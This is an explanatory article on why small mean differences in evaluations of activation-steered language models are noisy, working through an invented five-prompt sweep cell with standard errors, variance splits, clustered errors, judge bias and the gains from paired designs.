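# Small-sample noise in model evaluations: how many items a small mean difference needs before it counts as evidence

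## What is being compared when two versions of a model are scored on five items?

Researchers who modify a language model usually check the result by giving the old and new versions the same test prompts and comparing their average scores. Here, an *item* is one test prompt or question, and the *baseline* is the unmodified model. Part of any difference in scores is noise, which comes from chance in which items were chosen and which answers the models produced. Noise mostly averages out over thousands of items, but with only five, two versions that perform equally well on average can easily differ by a fraction of a point.

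The problem is acute in experiments on steering, because the usual procedure splits a limited budget over a large number of small comparisons.

### Steering, layers, strengths and sweeps

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces the next word. Models with seven or eight billion parameters typically have around thirty layers. Steering changes the model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) describes the simplest form of the method. It subtracts the model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", multiplies the difference by some number, and adds the result to the activations while the model answers an unrelated prompt.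 The answers then tend to be more affectionate. Later work mostly averages such differences over many contrasting pairs of texts.

The researcher must then choose two settings. The *layer* is where in the stack the vector is added, and the *strength* is the number that multiplies it. If $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength, steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, points out that both the intended effect and the damage to other abilities can vary sharply with the two settings. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, steering at early layers left performance near the unsteered level, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at some other layers made it worse. The right strength is also hard to guess. Too much makes the text degenerate, and *Towards Understanding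 Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice as still largely heuristic.

So researchers try everything. A *sweep* scores every combination in a grid of layers and strengths, and each combination is a *cell*. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use 22 layers and 5 strengths, which makes 110 cells. Because the best layer often differs from one behaviour to the next and from one model to the next, a researcher who relies on sweeps has to repeat the whole grid for each new setting. (Their paper is about ways to avoid doing so.)

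The model has to write a new answer for every item in every cell, so the number of answers is the number of cells times the number of items. Free-text answers must also be graded, normally by a *judge*, a second language model that assigns each answer a score. In their experiments with free-text answers, Hundia and colleagues use 32 prompts per cell, which comes to 3,520 answers for one behaviour in one model, and each answer needs one score for the behaviour and another for fluency. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, call exhaustive evaluation impractical for this reason and stop after 50 trials chosen by a search algorithm.

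The other way to save money is to use fewer items, which makes each cell's score noisier. Some serious work uses as few as five per cell. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark for steering methods, takes 10 instructions for each concept and generates answers at 14 steering strengths. It uses half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to score it, so the reported score for any single concept rests on five items. The headline averages are much more reliable because they pool 500 concepts. Even with so few items per concept, the design requires 70,000 answers for each steering method at each layer tested. A sweep can use larger cells if it covers fewer conditions. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports one over 31 layers and 3 strengths with 100 judged requests in every cell, or 9,300 answers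 in all.

### The example: five prompts in one cell of 110

Take an invented experiment with a grid of the same size as Hundia and colleagues', 22 layers by 5 strengths. The judge rates how strongly each answer shows the target behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10. The researcher has five prompts and collects one answer per prompt from the baseline and one per prompt in each cell. In the notation that statisticians would use, the number of items is $n = 5$, the number of answers per item is $K = 1$ and the number of cells is $m = 110$. One of the cells gives these scores:

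| Prompt | Baseline | Steered | Paired difference ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

The *paired difference* is the steered score minus the baseline score on the same prompt. The mean of the paired differences always equals the difference between the two column means, which here is +0.4. Someone writing this up would probably say that steering at this cell raised the mean score from 5.0 to 5.4. That is true, but it leaves out what the last column shows, which is that the score rose on two prompts, stayed the same on two and fell on one.

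### A claim about these prompts, or about prompts of this kind

The +0.4 might support the claim that the steered model does better on these five prompts, or the broader claim that it does better on prompts of this kind, meaning the whole population of prompts the researcher could have used.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a claim about the wider population of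 questions has to account for chance in which ones were included in the benchmark.

To make a claim about prompts like the five items, a researcher has to treat those items as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does this by supposing that a test's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The researcher then uses the sampled questions to estimate the average score over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short companion to Miller's paper, argues that researchers really want to know this population average, and that the observed average matters only as a guide to it.

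In this example, the choice of prompts can change the sign of the mean difference. Suppose that instead of prompt 1, which gained two points, the researcher had happened to write a prompt that lost one point, as prompt 5 did. The five differences would then be −1, +1, 0, 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.2. The researcher would report that steering lowered the score, even though the model and the vector were the same.

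The five prompts in a typical sweep are not a random sample. The researcher typed them in, perhaps because they seemed likely to bring out the behaviour. This is another reason to doubt a confident reading of +0.4. Statistical methods estimate how much a result would vary across similar prompts, but they cannot detect or correct the error from a biased choice of prompts. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing their instructions at random from an existing collection, Alpaca-Eval, so it is clear which population of prompts their results describe.

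Sometimes a claim about these particular prompts is all that anyone needs. A company may want to know whether an update broke any of a fixed list of questions that its product must handle well. A researcher debugging new code may only want to see whether the vector changes the output at all. Someone who wants to show that steering *can* raise a score needs only one prompt on which it reliably does. In these cases, there is no need to generalize to a wider population of prompts. Some noise remains, because a score of 6 on prompt 1 reflects only one of the answers the model might have given.

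NIST says the choice between the two kinds of accuracy depends on the evaluator's goals, but notes that evaluators often want to make the broader statement. Evaluators running a steering sweep almost certainly do, because they want to find a good layer and strength to use on other prompts.

### The statistical terms

The *standard deviation* measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. For the paired differences, the deviations from +0.4 are 1.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −1.4. Their squares add up to 5.2, dividing by 4 gives 1.3, and the square root of that is about 1.14. (The divisor is $n - 1$ and not $n$ because the five values lie closer to their own mean than to the population's, and the smaller divisor compensates.) This number, written $s_d$, estimates $\sigma_d$, the standard deviation of the differences over the entire population of prompts. The effect of steering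 varies from prompt to prompt by about a point, while the average effect in the table is less than half a point.

Now suppose the researcher discarded the five prompts, drew five new ones from the same population, scored the same cell again, and went on doing this for weeks. Each round would yield its own mean difference, perhaps +0.4, then −0.2, then +1.0. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those means. Nobody has to run the repeats, because one sample is enough for an estimate:

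$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.14}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.51$$

People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because that measures how much results vary from prompt to prompt. The standard error is more relevant here because the claim is about a mean.

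The *null hypothesis* is the default explanation that a test is meant to rule out. For this cell, it is that the true mean difference over all prompts of this kind is zero. This can be true even if steering changes individual answers. For example, the vector could raise the score on half of all prompts and lower it by the same amount on the other half.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In the example, that is the probability that five prompts would produce a mean difference of +0.4 or more, or of −0.4 or less, if steering at this cell had no effect on average. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation assumes that steering has no average effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.03 therefore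 does not mean there is a 3% chance that steering does nothing, although many readers take it that way. The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose this cell in advance. If the researcher instead picked it as the best of 110, there were 110 chances for a false positive.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the observed mean difference, computed by a procedure that would capture the true mean difference for this cell in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the experiment. For large sets of items, Miller computes the interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but with only five items the multiplier has to be larger. The interval is usually more informative than the p-value for somebody choosing a steering vector, because it shows, in points on the judge's scale, which true shifts, good and bad, are reasonably compatible with the five differences in the table.

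*Power* is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. The p-value, by contrast, is calculated assuming that steering has no average effect. If the true shift at this cell is +0.4, power is the proportion of possible sets of five prompts that would give a significant result. According to Anthropic's summary, a test with few questions is likely to detect only large underlying differences. When power is low, a non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that steering has no effect. A researcher can calculate power before generating any answers, but she first has to decide what shift would be worth finding and have at least a rough idea of $\sigma_d$.

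## Where does the noise in a small mean difference come from?

The standard error of 0.51 in the example depends on how much the five paired differences vary. They vary partly because steering may help more on some prompts than on others, and partly because a model usually gives different answers to the same prompt, which may get different scores. Errors in the judge's scoring add more variation. A researcher who wants a more precise result needs to know which of these sources is largest, because collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't reduce the variation between prompts.

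### Variance between items and within items

Miller starts with a single score and splits it in two:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the expected score on item $i$, meaning the average the model would get if it answered that item over and over. The random part, $\epsilon_i$, is how far this particular answer landed above or below that average. It averages zero on every item, so it is uncorrelated with the expected score, and the variances of the two parts (variance is the square of the standard deviation) simply add up. Averaging over $n$ independently drawn items then divides the total by $n$:

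$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is the variance between items, which is large when some items are much harder than others. $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of scores across repeated answers to item $i$, and $E[\sigma_i^2]$ is its average over items.

The same split works for paired differences. The expected score becomes the expected effect of steering on a prompt. The random part now comes from two answers, one from the baseline and one from the steered model, and because the model generates them independently, their within-item variances add. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the expected effect between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ for the combined within-prompt variance. If the researcher collects $K$ answers per prompt under each condition and averages their scores, then

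$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{n}$$

More prompts shrink both terms. More answers per prompt shrink only the second.

### What extra answers to the same prompts can do

To show how far resampling can go, Miller takes a test with right-or-wrong scores (1 or 0) in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. The variance within a question is $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6, so the total for one answer per question is 1/4. With $K$ answers it becomes

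$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the 1/12 doesn't depend on the number of answers. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 29% with four answers and by at most 42% with any number. In this example, unlimited answers to each of five questions give the same precision as one answer to each of 15.

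Having many answers per question can also make a result look more precise than it is. Five questions with a hundred answers each yield 500 scores, and putting $n = 500$ into the formula gives a standard error of about 0.022. For a claim about the population of questions, the correct figure is 0.13, almost six times as large. It comes from averaging the hundred scores for each question and then computing the standard error from the five averages. Miller warns against pooling the scores because answers to the same question are not independent draws from the population of questions.

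In the steering example, the paired differences have a variance of 1.3. With one answer per condition, nobody can tell how that divides, but suppose that repeated answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points under each condition. The within-prompt part is then 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which leaves 0.58 for real differences between prompts. On that assumption, these are the standard errors for one cell:

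| Prompts ($n$) | Answers per prompt ($K$) | Steered answers in the cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.34 |

Under the assumed split of the variance, twenty prompts answered once give a less noisy mean than five prompts answered a hundred times, with 20 answers instead of 500. For a fixed number of answers $T = nK$, using a new prompt for every answer minimizes the variance whatever the split. The variance is $\sigma_b^2/n + \sigma_w^2/T$. The second term is the same however the researcher distributes the answers, and the first is smallest when every answer goes to a new prompt.

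Resampling still makes sense in some cases. If the claim is only about these five prompts, the variance between prompts is irrelevant and the researcher needs more answers to each one. Sometimes no more items exist, or each takes a lot of work to write. In a sweep, extra baseline answers are also efficient because all 110 cells share them. Collecting ten baseline answers per prompt instead of one would require 45 more answers, on top of the 550 steered ones, and would lower the standard error in every cell from 0.51 to about 0.44.

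When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or piece of a word), the researcher can eliminate the within-item noise from sampling answers by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score. Miller recommends this wherever possible. The method does not work when the model has to write out its reasoning or, as in most steering sweeps, a free-text answer.

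### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the sampling temperature is another way to remove the randomness, but Miller advises against it unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature. The temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one.

His reason is easiest to see in a true/false test where the model's chance of being right at the normal temperature is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Every expected score is then 0 or 1, so the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance was already 1/4 at the normal temperature, so the researcher has not reduced it. She also can no longer reduce it by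 averaging several answers to each question, because every repeat would give the same answer.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 2/3 at the normal temperature to 3/4 at zero, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed the same trade-off in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from generating answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Some randomness can remain even at a temperature of zero. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists nondeterministic hardware among the sources of variation in evaluations, along with sampling, the test environment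 and the evaluation procedure.

### Which source is larger in practice

Miller's formulas apply whatever the two variances are, but he does not measure how much averaging helps on real tests. Wang measures this using millions of answers to individual questions and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from generating answers is typically larger than the noise from sampling the questions.

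On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling questions was typically less than half the standard error from generating answers. It was about a sixth when two training runs that started from the same model were compared on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. Averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference between those two runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

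Wang explains that language models resemble one another, so the same questions are hard for them. Subtracting one model's score from another's therefore cancels most of the variation in difficulty (a later section covers this covariance), but it does not cancel the randomness in each answer.

Sampling more answers per prompt is worthwhile when the set of prompts is fixed. HumanEval will not grow beyond 164 problems, so its users can only add answers. A researcher who can write or download more prompts should do that first. If generating answers adds far more noise than the choice of prompts, 20 answers give nearly as precise a mean on five prompts as on 20. Otherwise, spreading them over 20 prompts gives a much more precise mean.

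It is also unclear how well the finding applies to steering. Wang expects the largest gains from averaging in controlled comparisons of similar models, and the baseline and steered versions share the same underlying model. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, not from judges' ratings of a behavior, and a steering vector's effect may vary widely between prompts.

A researcher can measure the split by collecting several answers per prompt. The variance of the per-prompt averages overstates $\sigma_b^2$, because each average still contains some luck. Wang corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of $\sigma_w^2/K$. Without the correction, estimates from five answers per question on MATH500 were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Five prompts are too few for this measurement even with the correction, because Wang's simulations show typical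 errors of up to a quarter with 100 questions.

### How much steering effects differ between prompts

Direct evidence on steering suggests that $\sigma_b^2$ is often large. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or opinions, on two chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of the answer that showed the target behavior, minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line whose slope is the question's *steerability*. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it was meant to encourage.

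The method reads logits and samples no answers, so sampling randomness doesn't affect the results. The differences between questions are real differences in the vector's effect, and they were large for every behavior. Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, meaning the vector moved them the wrong way, and in several datasets almost half of the questions did this. In some datasets the slopes fell into two separate clusters, so hardly any questions had a slope near the average.

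Part of the spread came from features unrelated to the behavior. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labeled "A" and others when it was "B", and the same happened with "Yes" and "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors. These differences explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. In a five-prompt test, a chance imbalance in format, such as four of the five target answers being "Yes", could therefore shift the mean difference.

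In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering backfires in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 datasets, made vectors from seven prompt formats, and evaluated each vector on 500 questions per dataset. Every format raised the average, but steering moved about a third of the questions in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable.

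If a vector moves a third of all prompts the wrong way, three or more of a random five prompts will move the wrong way about 21% of the time. A researcher would then see most prompts get worse, even though the vector improves most prompts in the population. Only about 13% of random sets of five would contain no wrong-way prompt. If the vector moves 3% of all prompts the wrong way, all five will move the right way about 86% of the time. So five prompts can fairly show the direction of the effect for some behaviors, but the researcher doesn't know beforehand which ones.

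Some later work tries to predict how reliable steering will be. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the same project. It finds that steering is more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build the vector all differ in roughly the same direction, and when the activations for examples with and without the behavior overlap little. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a related measure on six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the scatter within the groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. It takes almost no compute, so a researcher could use it to decide which behaviors need more prompts. However, it predicts the average effect in a dataset, not the result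 on any one prompt, and the evidence is again from multiple-choice questions.

Increasing the steering strength does not reliably solve the problem. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logits but also degraded the text.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three other methods of controlling models on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Testing more prompts on one model makes the estimate for that model more precise but provides no information about other models.

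### Prompts that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that items are drawn independently, but test authors often write one template and fill in different names or topics, or ask several questions about the same passage. If steering happens to work well on one prompt from a template, it will probably work well on the others, so each additional prompt adds less information than the formulas assume.

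Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*. A cluster is a group of related items, and the method treats the clusters, not the items, as the independent draws. For paired differences, it adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(d_{i,c} - \bar{d})(d_{j,c} - \bar{d})}$$

When items in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the standard error grows because the products of their deviations from the mean are mostly positive. These products roughly cancel if the items are unrelated.

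The correction can be large. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors from the scores of Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Using the naive standard error on DROP amounts to assuming that the test has about nine times as many independent questions as it really does.

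In the steering example, suppose that prompts 1 and 2 came from one template and prompts 3, 4 and 5 from another. The deviations from the mean are 1.6 and 0.6 in the first group and −0.4, −0.4 and −1.4 in the second, so they have the same sign within each template. The formula raises the standard error from 0.51 to 0.66. This estimate is still unreliable, because the method needs many clusters to work well and there are only two here. If all five prompts came from one template, no formula could account for how the effect varies between templates, because the data would contain no information about it.

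### Random error in the judge

A judge may give the same answer a different score the second time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports scoring 312 outputs three times each, with the outputs coming from eight successive attempts at each of 39 tables. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of outputs. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 2.58 points and reached as much as 25.

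These errors matter most when a researcher uses the scores to pick a winner. In the table experiment, the three rounds of scoring agreed on which attempt or attempts were best for only 41% of the tables, although the attempts had not changed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found the same problem on a larger scale when one judge scored 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking.

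Random judging errors are part of the within-item variance, so they average out as the researcher adds prompts or answers. Scoring the same answer again helps least because it averages out only the judging errors, whereas scoring a new answer also averages out the random variation between answers. Repeated scoring makes sense mainly when answers are much more expensive to generate than to grade.

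The scale adds a little error as well. If the judge can give only whole points, the mean difference over five prompts moves in steps of 0.2. One more point for the baseline on any two prompts would have reduced the observed +0.4 to zero. The two zeros in the table may also be real shifts that were too small to change a 5 into a 6. If the judge's underlying opinions are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding adds roughly 1/12 to the variance of each score and 1/6 to the variance of a difference, a modest part of the 1.3 in the example.

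### Bias in the judge

A judge's errors can consistently point in the same direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) both examine this kind of error. If a judge favors steered answers by half a point on average, the mean difference approaches the true effect plus half a point. More items shrink the standard error around that wrong value, which makes a false conclusion look more certain.

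Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two scorings were enough to make a judge's results fairly reproducible, but the judges differed greatly in severity. On a Portuguese-language exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the same essays, even though all 12 had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

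A judge that takes two points off every answer does little harm in a paired comparison, because the baseline and steered answers lose the same amount and the difference is unaffected. This holds only if the same judge scores both. All five of the version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. On a scale of 1 to 10, a proportional shift would be about 1.2 points, three times the effect in the steering example. A researcher who reuses saved baseline scores after the provider has updated the judge model could therefore find an effect that is entirely due to the update.

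A bias that affects the two conditions differently is a more serious problem. Steering often changes the length or tone of an answer along with the target behavior, and judges are known to give higher scores to long and confident answers. Arawjo illustrates this with simulated data in which a new system prompt makes feedback better but shorter. The true improvement is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but because of the judge's bias toward length, the new version scores 0.08 points lower over 60 items. The bias hides a real effect here, but it would have exaggerated the effect if the better version had been longer.

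Arawjo's simulations show that researchers need more than the usual evidence for a judge, which is agreement with human raters on a small sample. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. A plausible reason is that a judge with little random error produces small standard errors, so even a slight bias becomes statistically significant, whereas the same bias in a noisier judge would not.

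He also gives an example in which six judges from different providers scored 860 real essays on four topics. Their average scores agreed substantially with those of trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judges' scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

Arawjo's solution is to have people score a random subset of the items and use their scores to estimate the judge's bias. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, for paired differences, the estimate is

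$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{judge, all items}} + \left(\bar{d}_{\text{human}} - \bar{d}_{\text{judge}}\right)_{\text{labeled items}}$$

The term in brackets measures how far the judge's differences depart from the human ones on the same items. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in that term, so it is not enough to subtract a rough guess at the bias and leave the rest of the analysis unchanged. Arawjo's version also gives the judge's scores less weight when they track the human scores poorly. In the simulated feedback example, 15 human-scored items per condition changed the estimate from −0.08 to +1.43, close to the true 1.5. In the essay example, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays people scored, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time.

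The correction depends on the quality of the human scores and on choosing the items at random. In a paired design, people have to score the same items under both conditions. Tuning the judge's instructions requires separate data, because a judge tuned on the human-scored items will look more accurate than it is.

The reduction in human scoring can be modest. With 30 human-scored items, 300 judge-scored items and a squared correlation of 0.4 between judge and human scores, the combined data are about as informative as 47 human-scored items. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored items per condition, and his software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. A cell with five prompts is well below that minimum, so it would be simpler for the researcher to score all ten answers herself.

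## How much does it help to score the same items under both conditions?

In the steering example, the baseline scores range from 3 to 7, a spread unrelated to the vector. If the researcher had scored the baseline on five prompts and the steered model on five others, chance differences between the two sets of prompts could easily have produced a one-point gap. Using the same prompts for both versions removes much of this risk without any extra scoring, as long as she then analyzes the difference on each prompt rather than the two averages.

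### The variance of a paired difference

Write $A$ for the steered score on a prompt and $B$ for the baseline score. If the two versions answer different prompts, the two averages are independent and their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B})_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}{n}$$

If they answer the same prompts, let $a$ and $b$ be the distances of the two scores on one prompt from their respective means. The difference then lies $a - b$ from its own mean, and the square of that is $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$. Averaging over prompts gives

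$$\text{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B})_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{n}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A, B)$, is the average of the products $ab$. It is positive when prompts that score high at baseline also tend to score high under steering.

In the example, the variances are 2.5 for the baseline and 4.3 for the steered model, and the covariance is 2.75, a correlation of about 0.84. The unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{6.8/5} \approx 1.17$. The paired one is $\sqrt{(6.8 - 5.5)/5} = \sqrt{1.3/5} \approx 0.51$, which matches the figure calculated directly from the five differences. Pairing cuts the standard error by more than half, and the researcher would need about 26 prompts for each version to get the same precision without it. Even with pairing, the observed difference of +0.4 is smaller than its standard error.

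She should not count on getting a correlation of 0.84 again, because with only five prompts the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99.

### Why the randomness in the answers stays

The covariance comes entirely from the expected scores, which vary together across prompts because some prompts are hard for both versions. The random parts of the two scores contribute nothing, because the model generates the answers independently.

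In the extreme case, a model is compared with itself, so the expected scores are identical and all the variation between prompts cancels. But, as Wang points out, the difference still has twice the variance of a single answer's random part. Suppose the researcher sets the steering strength to zero and runs the five prompts again. If scores for repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the mean difference is $\sqrt{0.72/5} \approx 0.38$. With whole-point scores, about four in ten such experiments would show a mean difference of at least 0.4 in either direction.

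In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 went through the same 18 flawed problems twice under the same prompt and rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second. The totals were close, but the model gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 problems.

### How strongly scores correlate

When the two sets of scores have equal variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the mean difference by $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets. A correlation of 0.3 therefore removes 30% of the variance.

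Miller gives an example of two models whose expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This seems to be a slip, since the covariance is 1/24 and his own formula therefore gives $1/6 - 2/24 = 1/12$, a cut of one half.

Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular tests. In Wang's data, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on many right-or-wrong tests is about equal to the variance of one model's scores, which suggests a correlation of about 0.5.

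Scores from related models can be much more strongly correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Three pairs from the calme line of fine-tuned models had correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.99. Reflection-70B, from a different line, had correlations of only 0.46 and 0.45 with the models just above and below it. In a separate set of 40 comparisons among five smaller models, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

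A steered model shares every parameter with its baseline, so at low steering strengths it should behave more like a calme sibling than like an unrelated model. But a common origin doesn't guarantee a high correlation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Kotawala's figures give a correlation of 0.74 between Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, compared with 0.68 between Llama-3-8B and Google's unrelated gemma-7b. Random variation in the answers also limits the correlation, so two runs of the unmodified baseline in the example would correlate at only about 0.86 under the assumption above.

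Strong steering can destroy the correlation. Because the steered score is the baseline score plus the difference $d$,

$$\text{Cov}(A, B) = \text{Var}(B) + \text{Cov}(B, d)$$

If the vector adds about the same amount on every prompt, the last term is near zero (0.25 in the example) and the covariance stays high. If the vector is strong enough to push every answer to a 9, the prompt that started at 3 gains six points and the one that started at 7 gains two, so the last term is −2.5 and cancels the first term. The steered scores then no longer depend on the prompt, and the standard error is 0.71 with or without pairing. The same happens if the text degenerates and every answer gets a 1.

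This matters little when the effect is four points. The difficult cells are at intermediate strengths, where some answers improve and others get much worse. The correlation there may be low or even negative, and a negative correlation makes the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error is still the right one for these data. Because the correlation can vary with strength, the researcher cannot measure $s_d$ at a mild setting and assume that it holds across the grid.

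### Keeping everything else the same

Pairing works best when the two conditions differ only in the steering. The same judge should score both, because some judges are harsher than others and judges can also disagree about which answers are better. In *RuozhiBench* (2025), a test built on trick questions, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed fairly well as judges, but Claude 3.5's scores correlated much less with theirs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between judges, yet the choice of judge still changed the estimated gain from a model update.

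The judge's instructions should also be identical in both conditions, including their order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favor score options at particular positions in the rubric (the list of scores and their meanings). When a judge rates several criteria at once, the order of the criteria shifts the scores too. A researcher who asks for behavior and fluency scores in one prompt should keep them in the same order for both conditions. If she shuffles the rubric to reduce the bias, she should use the same shuffles for both.

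Weak steering sometimes leaves an answer unchanged. *Scoring What Matters* notes that identical answers contribute zero to the difference under any judge. The researcher can record the zero without calling the judge, which saves money and avoids a spurious difference if the judge scores the same text inconsistently.

If there are $K$ answers per prompt, the evaluator should average each prompt's scores within each condition, subtract one average from the other, and compute the standard error from the $n$ differences. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, averaging cut the paired standard error from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2, but cut the unpaired one only from about 6 to 4. Averaging reduces the randomness in the answers, which pairing leaves in place, but the unpaired error still includes the differences in difficulty between prompts.

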